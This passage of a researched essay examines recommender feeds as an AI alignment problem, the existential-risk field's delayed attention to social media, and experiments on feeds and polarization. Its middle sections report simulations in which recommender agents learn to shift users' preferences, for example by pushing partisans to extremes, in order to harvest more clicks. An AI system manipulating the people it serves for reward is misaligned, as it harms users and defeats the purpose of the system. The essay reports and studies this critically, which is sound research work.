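Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, was the critic who had doubted that anyone could tell which changes to a feed would help. He first checked the evidence of harm, which consisted of four links. Two led to news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third led to a paper on users' beliefs about Facebook's algorithm, which if anything described people using Facebook to keep up relationships. The fourth did say that phones reduce people's mental capacity, but Shah asked why recommender systems were to blame when the cause could just as easily be email. He was unsure whether there was a major problem.

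He also argued that people who mainly wanted to align advanced AI should do whatever work seemed best for that, which he did not expect to be work on feeds. Vendrov and Nixon's own scores support him on this point. They gave direct work on AI risk one to four points more than the indirect route, which means three to a hundred times as much good, although 80,000 Hours would call a gap of three points or fewer a close call.

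On October 18, 2021, Vendrov added a note to the post with his concession about the evidence. He argued that the main argument still holds despite it. That is fair for the argument from AI alignment, which depends only on feeds being a useful place to practice, but less fair for the direct estimate, since a 1 percent loss of wellbeing is itself a claim about harm.

They still disagreed about whether a feed resembles a dangerous AI. Shah thought the core of the alignment problem was a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it has not met before, and that recommenders don't do this. Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward, and that these could carry out complex new sequences. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this. He thought most such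 systems repeat whatever worked in the past, and that only the largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, might be exceptions. Neither cited evidence from a working feed.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender didn't know what "aligned" meant for his own product, a more basic difficulty. People surely preferred his recommendations to random ones, but they said they wanted uplifting documentaries and watched crime shows, and few rated anything. If Netflix recommended what people said they wanted and more of them canceled, he could not say which preference was the true one. This is a problem for the proposal, but it also helps explain its appeal. If nobody can specify what people want from a list of films, specifying what they want from a much more powerful system will be harder.

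Another commenter argued that the problem was not technical, because the algorithms were already doing what their creators intended, which was to maximize engagement. On this account, the fault lies with the company rather than the software. The argument has considerable merit, but it doesn't cover every case. When YouTube rewarded clicks, for example, it got misleading thumbnails that it did not want.

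### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that software trained to maximize clicks can succeed either by showing people what they like or by changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so the software would learn to push users toward extremes. He counted "the resurgence of fascism" among the results.

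In a simple example of the mechanism, a user whose tastes the system leaves alone clicks with probability 0.5 in each round. The system can instead show material that shifts those tastes, which lowers the probability to 0.2 in that round but raises it to 0.8 in every later round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shift the user first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

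A system that maximizes clicks in the current round leaves the user alone, because 0.5 is more than 0.2. The two strategies tie over two rounds, and a system that maximizes clicks over three rounds shifts the user. The goal is the same in each case, and the software can arrive at shifting the user without any concept of persuasion, simply by finding which sequence gets more clicks.

The result depends on how reliably the system can change people. Suppose the shift works with probability *q*, and a user who resists it keeps clicking at 0.5. The expected total is 1.2 + 0.6*q*, which beats 1.5 only if *q* is above one half. It is fairly easy to show someone a slightly better match for their present tastes but hard to change their politics, so the second strategy might never be worthwhile for a real system. Russell wrote as though feeds were already doing this. Three years later he co-wrote a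 paper acknowledging that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

According to Quanta Magazine's (2020) summary, Russell's remedy was to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people. Feeds illustrate a problem with this remedy, because a machine could also satisfy preferences by creating ones that are easy to satisfy.

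### Experiments on simulated users

If only far-sighted systems have an incentive to shift users, a company might avoid the danger by training its software to look only one step ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether that works. In one of its games, an agent chooses each round between "cooperate" and "defect", which adds half a point now but subtracts a full point next round. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary learning programs almost always did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. The agents often began to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, although each copy still learned only from the current round.

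Companies do something similar when they test versions of a feed for several weeks and keep the one that people use most. Each version might optimize only for the next click, but the selection would favor any that happened to make using the feed more of a habit.

The researchers also simulated a news feed in which they assumed that each article raised a user's interest in its topic. Selection among copies made the predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further, though the extra change appeared only in systems that were right more than 60 percent of the time. Moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from users it had changed, worked in the simple games but did not work well in the news feed. Krueger and colleagues thanked the AI safety team at the Future of Humanity Institute for its feedback, so by 2020 part of the existential-risk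 field was helping with research on recommenders.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a simulated system 30 chances to recommend left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles to a user. Drawing on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan. With a left-wing user, the system learned a strategy in three stages:

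1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked.
2. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. These made the user more left-wing.
3. In the second half it showed left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

It did the reverse to right-wing users and did neither to centrists, because nothing it showed them would change them. This is the same as the toy case, except that the software found the strategy by itself.

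However, a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most popular source earned about as many clicks. Manipulation therefore earned the system very few extra clicks, even in a world designed to make it possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans thought the similar scores were more concerning, because the system kept settling on the harmful strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. The same result is encouraging for a company, since it suggests that giving up manipulation might lose it few clicks.

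Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect such shifts before a company releases a system. This is the paper that Russell co-wrote. Their method uses records of past behavior to predict how people's tastes would develop under a new recommender, then compares the result with two baselines: the tastes people started with, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers called "natural". They scored what users chose by their tastes at the time and by both baselines:

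| Simulated recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement by changing its users' preferences so that they enjoyed things they would earlier have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30 percent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues called slight but that few advertising businesses would accept. They had also designed the simulated users so that manipulation would increase engagement, and said that this would not be true in every real setting.

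Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Nobody's tastes develop under a random feed, and a system that kept people's tastes fixed would serve teenagers poorly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline, but acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of development.

### Evidence from real platforms

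Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests a direct test for real feeds. A system exploits its users if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations could not change anyone. Only the company that runs a feed could attempt this comparison, and it would have to simulate the users who could not be changed.

A randomized experiment on a live platform provides some evidence of a weaker effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that a temporary campaign for a social good changed what users did, and that the recommender learned from their new behavior and rearranged their feeds. The platform was still more engaging after the campaign ended. This shows that a recommender can turn a brief change in people's behavior into a lasting one. But the people who ran the campaign started the change, so the experiment doesn't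 show a system planning to change anyone.

Users can also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own tastes, and finds that they sometimes end up better off than passive users despite seeing less. But to resist, users must be somewhat aware that they are being steered, and the simulated partisans were not.

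### Other ways to rank a feed

Researchers can try to give feeds a better goal, whether or not feeds manipulate anyone. The best-known proposal is bridging-based ranking, which favors posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose one post would get a reaction from 60 percent of left-wing users and 4 percent of right-wing users, and another from 30 percent of each. If the two groups are the same size, a feed that ranks by engagement puts the divisive post first, because 32 percent of all users would react to it, compared with 30 percent for the other. A bridging feed could score each post by the lower of its two reaction rates, and the second post would then win by 30 percent to 4. X already uses a related rule for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. It publishes a note only if people who tend to disagree with each other rate it helpful.

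Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative designs on Facebook, Reddit and X. Jonathan Stray works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, so this experiment is partly a product of the view that feeds are an alignment problem. A browser extension rearranged the feeds of volunteers for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Of 9,386 participants, about 2,700 kept their normal feeds, and each of the others got one of these:

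- a feed that raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- the same feed, which also lowered insults and moral outrage
- a feed that replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties
- a feed that replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- a feed with added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics

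On average, the new feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. The figures on time are more relevant to the question of misaligned goals. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's own ranking had been close to the best possible at holding people's attention, outsiders could not have improved on it by rearranging posts on desktop computers. A system that missed such an easy gain is unlikely to have learned the long-term manipulation in the simulations, although X may have been optimizing for something other than time on a desktop.

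Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Vendrov and Nixon had defined alignment by what the user would want on reflection. A bridging feed aims instead to improve relations between groups, and an individual user may enjoy it less. A designer who wants to replace engagement as the goal therefore has to decide whether to put the user or society first.

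The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes another experiment on alternative feeds, from which the researcher Jason Burton concluded that feeds need not divide or mislead people. The university added that platforms may hesitate to adopt such designs if the designs threaten their business model.

Tournesol, the project Hoang helped build, replaces behavioral signals with volunteers' comparisons of videos. The original *Tournesol* paper turned these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers the first of two videos is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first video's score minus the second's. A one-point lead means a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. The software looks for the scores that best fit all the comparisons. Developers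 use the same model to train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of responses.

Contributors can also say how strongly they prefer a video, which the basic model doesn't take into account. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) extends the model so that a more decisive win never lowers the winner's score. A later revision of *Solidago* (2022), which describes the site's scoring system, reports more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. The average video has therefore appeared in only about eleven comparisons, made by people who care enough about recommendations to volunteer. YouTube collects more data than that on a popular video in seconds, but its data shows what people watched, not what they thought others should see, which is what Tournesol collects.

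Vendrov and Nixon had predicted in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that companies would adopt better feeds once somebody showed that they worked and were profitable. Stray's experiment supplied some of that proof, at least for X. But according to the team's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, one of the most common questions was whether a platform would ever adopt such a feed. Several members of the team have since begun building open-source ranking software for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets users choose their own feeds.

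## Why the field looked elsewhere

Vendrov, Hoang and Russell all published their arguments about feeds in 2019 or 2020, but they could have made them years earlier. Facebook had ranked posts by popularity since 2009, and researchers in the field had worried about machines with badly chosen goals for longer than that. An explanation of the delay has to account for why nobody applied that worry to feeds in 2012, and why several people did within a few years of the 2016 votes.

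Timing rules out some explanations. Few people were working on social media feeds before 2016, so crowding can't explain why existential-risk researchers neglected them then. The definition of existential risk can't explain why researchers later turned to feeds, because a definition that excluded them in 2012 still excluded them in 2020. A constant obstacle might still have caused some of the delay if it took a shock as large as the 2016 votes to overcome it, but then the shock would explain much of the change.

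Most economists, legislators and journalists also took up the subject only after the votes, at most about three years before existential-risk researchers did. Anything peculiar to those researchers, such as their forum etiquette or their donors, can therefore explain only that much of their delay. The rest of the delay must have a cause that affected nearly everyone.

Six explanations are worth testing. From best supported to worst, they are:

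| Explanation | Did it change around 2016? | Would it also explain other experts' delay? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about the internet | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Small size | Yes, gradually | No | Moderate |
| Definitions of risk | Hardly | No | Moderate for the delay, weak for the turn |
| Members' backgrounds | Little | No | Weak to moderate |
| Avoidance of partisan topics | No | No | Weak |
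| Ties to technology donors | Yes, but they grew as the silence ended | No | Very weak |

### Optimism about the internet

Optimism about the internet may explain why researchers said so little about the political and epistemic effects of social media. The record roughly fits this explanation. Researchers and other experts described the internet mainly as a benefit, and interest in its harms rose after events weakened that optimism. Bostrom and Caplan, for example, had both treated communication technology as a help to humanity. By December 2020, when Wiblin and Harris recorded their interview, worry about social media feeds was so common that the introduction remarked "it's hard to remember how recently it was a fringe view".

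No researcher at the institutes appears to have published an account of considering work on social media feeds before 2016 and deciding against it. The nearest thing is an interview by Wiblin (2017), *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*. Galef had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and had recently hosted a dinner debate on whether technology companies' hold on people's attention was a serious problem. One guest called it a threat to happiness and to the fabric of society, and thought effective altruists should take it more seriously by their own standards.

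Galef was not confident in the studies linking apps to depression and anxiety, though she said really good evidence would have made her "pretty concerned". She also thought people should judge for themselves. If users knew how much time they spent on an app and how it affected them, and still turned down tools to limit it, she would not say it was hurting them. The guest replied that technology had corrupted everyone too thoroughly for such choices to count. Someone at the dinner called this "false consciousness", the Marxist term for people's failure to see their own interests.

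Galef liked Twitter, where she could watch social scientists argue about statistical standards. Wiblin, a prominent effective altruist, called it dystopian and admitted that he read it every day. He later told Harris that in 2016 he had become hooked on political posts that made him angry. He treated this as a bad habit and made a rule against following people who wrote too many of them. By 2020 he had blocked his feeds and no longer knew his own passwords. He also said his training in economics made him skeptical that a product could be bad for the people who chose it, unless he could identify a market failure.

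Both interviews took place after the votes, so they are only indirect evidence about 2012. Optimism is also a rather shallow explanation. It amounts to saying that researchers weren't worried about feeds because hardly anyone was, which comes close to restating the question. It does not explain why Pariser's 2011 warning had so little effect on people who prided themselves on taking unpopular warnings seriously.

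### Too few researchers

A small field will leave gaps by chance and fill some of them as it grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 researchers each pick one of 200 equally worthy topics at random. The chance that nobody picks a particular topic is (199/200)⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. With 200 researchers it falls to 37 percent, and with 400 to 13 percent. Researchers do not choose at random, but the calculation shows that a field can neglect a subject without being biased against it.

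The timing fits fairly well, since the field was tiny at first and was growing by 2016. In *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*, Beckstead, who made grants for Open Philanthropy, said effective altruists should have spent money sooner to expand work on the long-term future. He still wished the field were larger.

But the field's small size explains a lack of papers better than a lack of mentions. Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which covered supervolcanoes, could have included a heading on social media without extra staff. The forums also had many unpaid contributors who could write about whatever interested them, and a blog post takes far less work than a research program. Yet none of them made a well-known case before 2016 that ranked feeds endangered civilization.

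### What counted as a risk

It is tempting to say that researchers ignored feeds because they counted only mass death or extinction. That was never quite true. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, set out a fuller typology that Bostrom published in 2013. It counts four outcomes as existential catastrophes:

- Humanity goes extinct before it reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is possible.
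- Humanity survives but never gets there, because civilization collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stagnates.
- Humanity gets there in an irredeemably flawed way.
- Humanity gets there and is ruined before it fulfills its potential.

A society that permanently lost the ability to settle questions of fact might stagnate, which would put it in the second group. Permanence is the harder condition to establish, because nobody in 2012 could have shown that the damage from a website would last forever, and it would be difficult to show now.

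Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge center, so their criticism came from inside the field. They argued that Bostrom's definition assumed a vision of the future that few people share. That vision drew on transhumanism (the hope that technology will produce better kinds of beings than humans), total utilitarianism (the view that more happy lives make a better world) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now). Under this definition, extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes.

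One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the paper tried to cover too much and often cited objections without arguing for them. Cremer and Kemp answered that a critique of a whole approach had to be broad, and that they were pointing out open questions. Another reader saw no problem in communities with different values specializing in different causes. The exchange leaves open whether a more representative field would have noticed the danger of social media feeds, since most of the public had not noticed it either.

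Ord's wording in 2020, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is close to Bostrom's, so the turn did not follow a new definition. But some researchers had begun to sort risks differently. As Cremer and Kemp describe it, a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues distinguished hazards, which cause harm, from vulnerabilities, which make that harm so great, and exposure, which is how hazards reach people. The same year, Avin and colleagues classified catastrophes by the critical system under threat, the way the damage spreads, and the reasons people fail to prevent or contain it.

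Social media feeds fit these schemes much more easily than a list of direct causes of catastrophe. Under them, a misinformed public counts as a vulnerability in a pandemic and as a reason for failing to contain one. The schemes seem to have helped, since Shahar Avin later co-wrote the 2020 Cambridge report on epistemic security. But few people used them. In May 2021, Google Scholar showed 24 citations for the paper by Liu and colleagues and 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk combined. Cremer and Kemp called the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer. Caplan had shown in 2008 that researchers could discuss an amplifier of other risks without changing any definition, so the main obstacle was probably the habit of looking for direct causes.

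### Philosophers and programmers

Beckstead described a "founder effect" in effective altruism. The movement grew up largely in Oxford, San Francisco and Berkeley, and catered to the people who paid attention to it. It therefore attracted many people with technical training from elite universities, who looked for problems they could solve.

Galef's education shows how such people could drift away from the study of politics. She started college intending to major in political science, then moved to economics and finally to statistics because she wanted more rigorous answers. She didn't blame political scientists, since nobody can run randomized trials on countries or replay history. But Facebook's 2010 experiment with voting reminders was a randomized trial, and the political scientist James Fowler helped lead it. Researchers with closer ties to his discipline would have been more likely to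 hear about it and to ask how else Facebook could affect an election.

Beckstead offered a more general reason for such gaps. He said researchers organize their fields around methods that have worked and distrust questions that don't suit those methods. He was explaining why machine-learning researchers had been slow to take up AI safety, but the same could be true of existential-risk researchers and the media. In 2018, when Facebook's troubles were widely reported, Wiblin asked him whether effective altruists might be rationalizing their way past some other important consideration, and Beckstead said he did not see one.

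In January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, made a harsher version of this criticism in an anonymous post of more than 20,000 words. They described the typical member as a young white man who had studied philosophy, mathematics, computing or economics at an elite university. They argued that people with such similar backgrounds would share blind spots, and complained that 80,000 Hours showed little interest in people from the humanities and social sciences. The description was a caricature and they offered no data on research topics, but it matches what Beckstead had said.

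Researchers' training probably had more influence on the questions they asked about social media than on when they took up the subject. If backgrounds were the main cause of the delay, newcomers from political science or communication should have led the turn, but Russell is a computer scientist, Hoang is a mathematician and Seger is a philosopher of science. Programmers should also have had a head start, because feeds are software. Once they took up the subject, Russell asked whether the software had the right goal, for example, and Seger asked how a society acquires knowledge.

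### The norm against partisan topics

Yudkowsky's advice in *Politics is the Mind-Killer* is narrower than the title suggests. He was annoyed by writers who used current politics to illustrate other subjects. His example was a standard puzzle in AI: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both, so was Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky thought this would distract readers and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He suggested Louis XVI for anyone who needed a political example. But he also wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical", and told writers whose subject was political to discuss it without blaming a whole party.

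Some readers drew a broader lesson. One commented in 2011, "It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk." A good objection in the same discussion was that courts are adversarial too, so by the same reasoning LessWrong should have stopped discussing the Amanda Knox murder case. Other members attacked the slogan directly, including in a 2012 post called *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*.

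Of the explanations so far, avoidance of partisan subjects fits the timing worst. In 2012, a post about how Facebook ranked its users' updates would not have offended either party. After November 2016, anyone who said that false news had helped Trump was taking a side. If researchers had been silent because they wanted to avoid partisan subjects, they should have become more reluctant to discuss feeds after 2016, but they became less reluctant.

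The norm against discussing politics persisted after the field began to discuss social media. LessWrong's moderators posted a notice about election discussion in January 2020, and *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025) argued that nonpartisan habits still led effective altruists to censor themselves and left political research with very little money. Its main example was the Trump administration's 2025 cuts to foreign aid, which it called probably the biggest global health event of the decade and said had surprised most of the community. The writer suspected that Yudkowsky's slogan had been influential, but also mentioned fear of antagonizing politicians, legal limits on American charities, and a preference for issues that the public ignores. The writer still thought most members should stay largely nonpartisan.

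The norm against discussing politics was strongest on the forums, and it did not stop Scott Alexander from writing about partisan hatred in 2014 or Bostrom from publishing Caplan's work on totalitarianism. At most, it discouraged some readers from following politics closely enough to notice how it was changing.

### Money from Facebook and other technology companies

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Open Philanthropy, so the field's largest donor owes its fortune to a product the field ignored. It is reasonable to suspect that this influenced what the field studied, but most of the money came late. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority only in March 2015. That August, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*, it gave $1,186,000 to an AI research program to which Elon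 Musk, who did not own a social network until he bought Twitter in 2022, had committed $10 million.

Larger grants followed. In 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported $5.5 million for Russell's new center at Berkeley. Bostrom's institute received a £13.3 million grant in 2018, according to a passage in a newsletter by the political scientist Daniel Drezner. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million that Open Philanthropy had given by December 2021 for work on AI risks, not all of it about existential risk, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

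The field had an older link to Facebook through Peter Thiel, the company's first outside investor and a board member from 2005 to 2022. He was already giving money in 2006 to the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, co-founded the Cambridge center. So technology founders supported the field during the years when it said little about social media, and many of its members had friends in the industry.

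Researchers began to speak up as more Facebook money arrived, which suggests that the money had not kept them quiet. Open Philanthropy paid to launch Russell's center, and three years later Russell was blaming social media feeds for the resurgence of fascism. Galef's dinners were part of a project she ran as a contractor for Open Philanthropy, so money from a Facebook fortune helped pay for a debate on whether Facebook was harming people. Moskovitz was also involved in politics himself. In September 2016, he and Tuna pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump, and a commenter in *Has EA given up on politics* suggested that people could see his donations as effective altruism's tacit support for the Democrats.

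There is better evidence that researchers feared their funders in general. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) wrote that she and Kemp had gone through 28 versions of their paper and more than 20 reviewers. She said that some of the reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared losing money from effective altruist donors over criticism of central figures. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted".

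The funders' replies were friendly. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to help pay for more such criticism. Another grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions in his decisions. A third wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". In 2024 the paper became a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

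The anonymous writers of 2023 thought such promises were sincere but insufficient, because applicants could see which projects won grants and how closely donors and leading scholars knew one another, and many would keep quiet to be safe. One skeptic replied that the movement was unusually open to criticism, and asked who, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious consequences for criticizing it. This fear is hard to measure, because people who keep quiet leave no record. But Cremer described a fear of criticizing effective altruism's leading figures, and did not say that anyone had warned her against criticizing Facebook.

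No evidence shows that a donor discouraged work on social media feeds. Two other explanations are plausible but remain conjecture: researchers with friends at Facebook may have thought too highly of the company, and the growth in AI safety grants may have drawn people away from other subjects.

Money can still make people less attentive to a danger, as a case involving a different donor showed. In 2022, an entrant in a contest for criticism of effective altruism warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the movement's largest donors. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and did not win a prize. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. No comparable case involving Facebook has come to light.

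## Do feeds change political opinions and hostility?

Whether the field's delay mattered depends partly on how much harm social media was doing. Before 2016 almost nobody outside the companies could have measured that harm, but since 2018 academics have run more than a dozen randomized experiments on social media. In most of them, changing the feed affected what people saw, and sometimes how long they stayed, but had little effect on their political attitudes. The main exceptions come from X, where one team found a small change in hostility and another found a change in opinions.

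### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, 17 academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on the largest set of these experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of users to a feed with the newest posts first for three months and left the others on the normal ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

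People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer insults and slurs. The researchers detected no change in how much these users disliked the other party, how extreme their views on issues were, or how much they knew about politics.

A companion experiment, also with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed every reshared post from some users' feeds. In Scott Alexander's account of 2014, outrage spreads through reshares, so this was a fair test of his idea. These users saw far less political news but became no less polarized. They also knew less about current events, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy than untrustworthy sources.

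In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested Pariser's fear that people see only their own side. For three months they pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Among 23,377 participants, such posts made up 54 percent of the normal feed and 36 percent of the altered one. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarization and belief in false claims.

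A study that detects no change may still have missed a small one. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift that large would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Seven of their eight estimates were no larger than 0.03, which would move the same person by about one percentile.

One likely reason is that politics takes up little of the feed. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also get political information from television, friends and family. The experiment's main weakness is that participants had already used Facebook for years, so it could not measure the effects of those years. For ethical reasons, the researchers also reduced like-minded content but did not test increasing it, which might change polarization by a larger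 amount.

Two later papers from the same project reported similar results. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) describes an experiment that removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. Among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, the researchers detected no effect on polarization, knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements had gone to the parties' own supporters, leaving few people to convert.

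*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. The removal cut people's exposure to those sources by about 70 percent but had no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of such content before.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, called this good science but warned against reading too much into it. He noted in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice, so sources that misled people more carefully would have passed as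 reliable.

### Objections to the Meta experiments

A more technical objection is that Meta altered the feed that the researchers used for comparison. After the election, it made 63 emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent.

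The emergency changes could considerably alter the experiment's finding about exposure. Guess and colleagues found 41 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 59 views in the ranked feed for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's figure by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the figure without them would have been about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), and the ranked feed would have shown only 22 percent less untrustworthy content. The true correction is probably smaller, since the drop began about six weeks into the experiment.

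The objection is less of a problem for the finding about attitudes. People on the chronological feed saw considerably more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, and their views still did not change detectably. But Facebook's ranked feed had unusually little untrustworthy content for part of the experiment, so the result is weaker evidence about the feed's ordinary ranking, such as the one used in 2016.

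Timing is another problem, because most voters have firm opinions by the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign. But in another of the project's experiments, about a fifth of the control group reported voting differently from how they had said they would two months earlier.

Meta's involvement also made some people suspicious. The academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" because Meta had influenced which questions the researchers could ask. There is no sign that Meta altered the results, but the academics could study only what the company allowed.

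### Leaving the platforms altogether

Experiments that rearrange people's feeds still keep them on Facebook, so other researchers have paid people to leave. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023, later updated) summarizes the largest such experiment, led by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for one week.

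Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations among people who left either platform. This could easily be chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news and may have become slightly better at recognizing false claims. The experiment ruled out effects on turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points. Its main weakness is that six weeks away may not undo an effect that took years to build.

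Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, ran a similar experiment during the French presidential election of April 2022. They assigned about half of 2,246 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for several weeks in return for €80, and found no overall effect on political or social polarization. But partway through, fewer than four in ten of those assigned to deactivate reported staying off their feeds entirely.

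Two earlier experiments had produced opposite results. Americans who gave up Facebook for a month before the 2018 congressional elections became less polarized. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who gave it up in July 2019, during the week that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide, became more hostile to other ethnic groups. The researchers in the Bosnian experiment suspected that people who stayed on Facebook saw expressions of sorrow from other groups, while those who left talked mostly to members of their own ethnic group. If so, the effect of leaving a platform depends on what people do instead, and Facebook could increase hostility in one country while reducing it in another.

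### Rabbit holes on YouTube

YouTube's critics say its recommendations lead viewers step by step toward extreme videos. Naijia Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with four experiments and nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, and gave some viewers balanced recommendations and others slanted ones. The recommendations influenced what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The viewing sessions were short, so the experiments cannot rule out an effect from months of slanted videos. They also cannot rule out an effect on the few people who go looking for extreme videos.

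Those results seem to conflict with audits in which researchers used automated accounts to browse YouTube and received increasingly extreme recommendations. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to show how both could be true. Their recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched. When simulated users started with a far-right video and then picked at random, as a bot does, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13 percent to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users picked what they liked, most ignored the extreme videos, and the system learned to recommend fewer of them.

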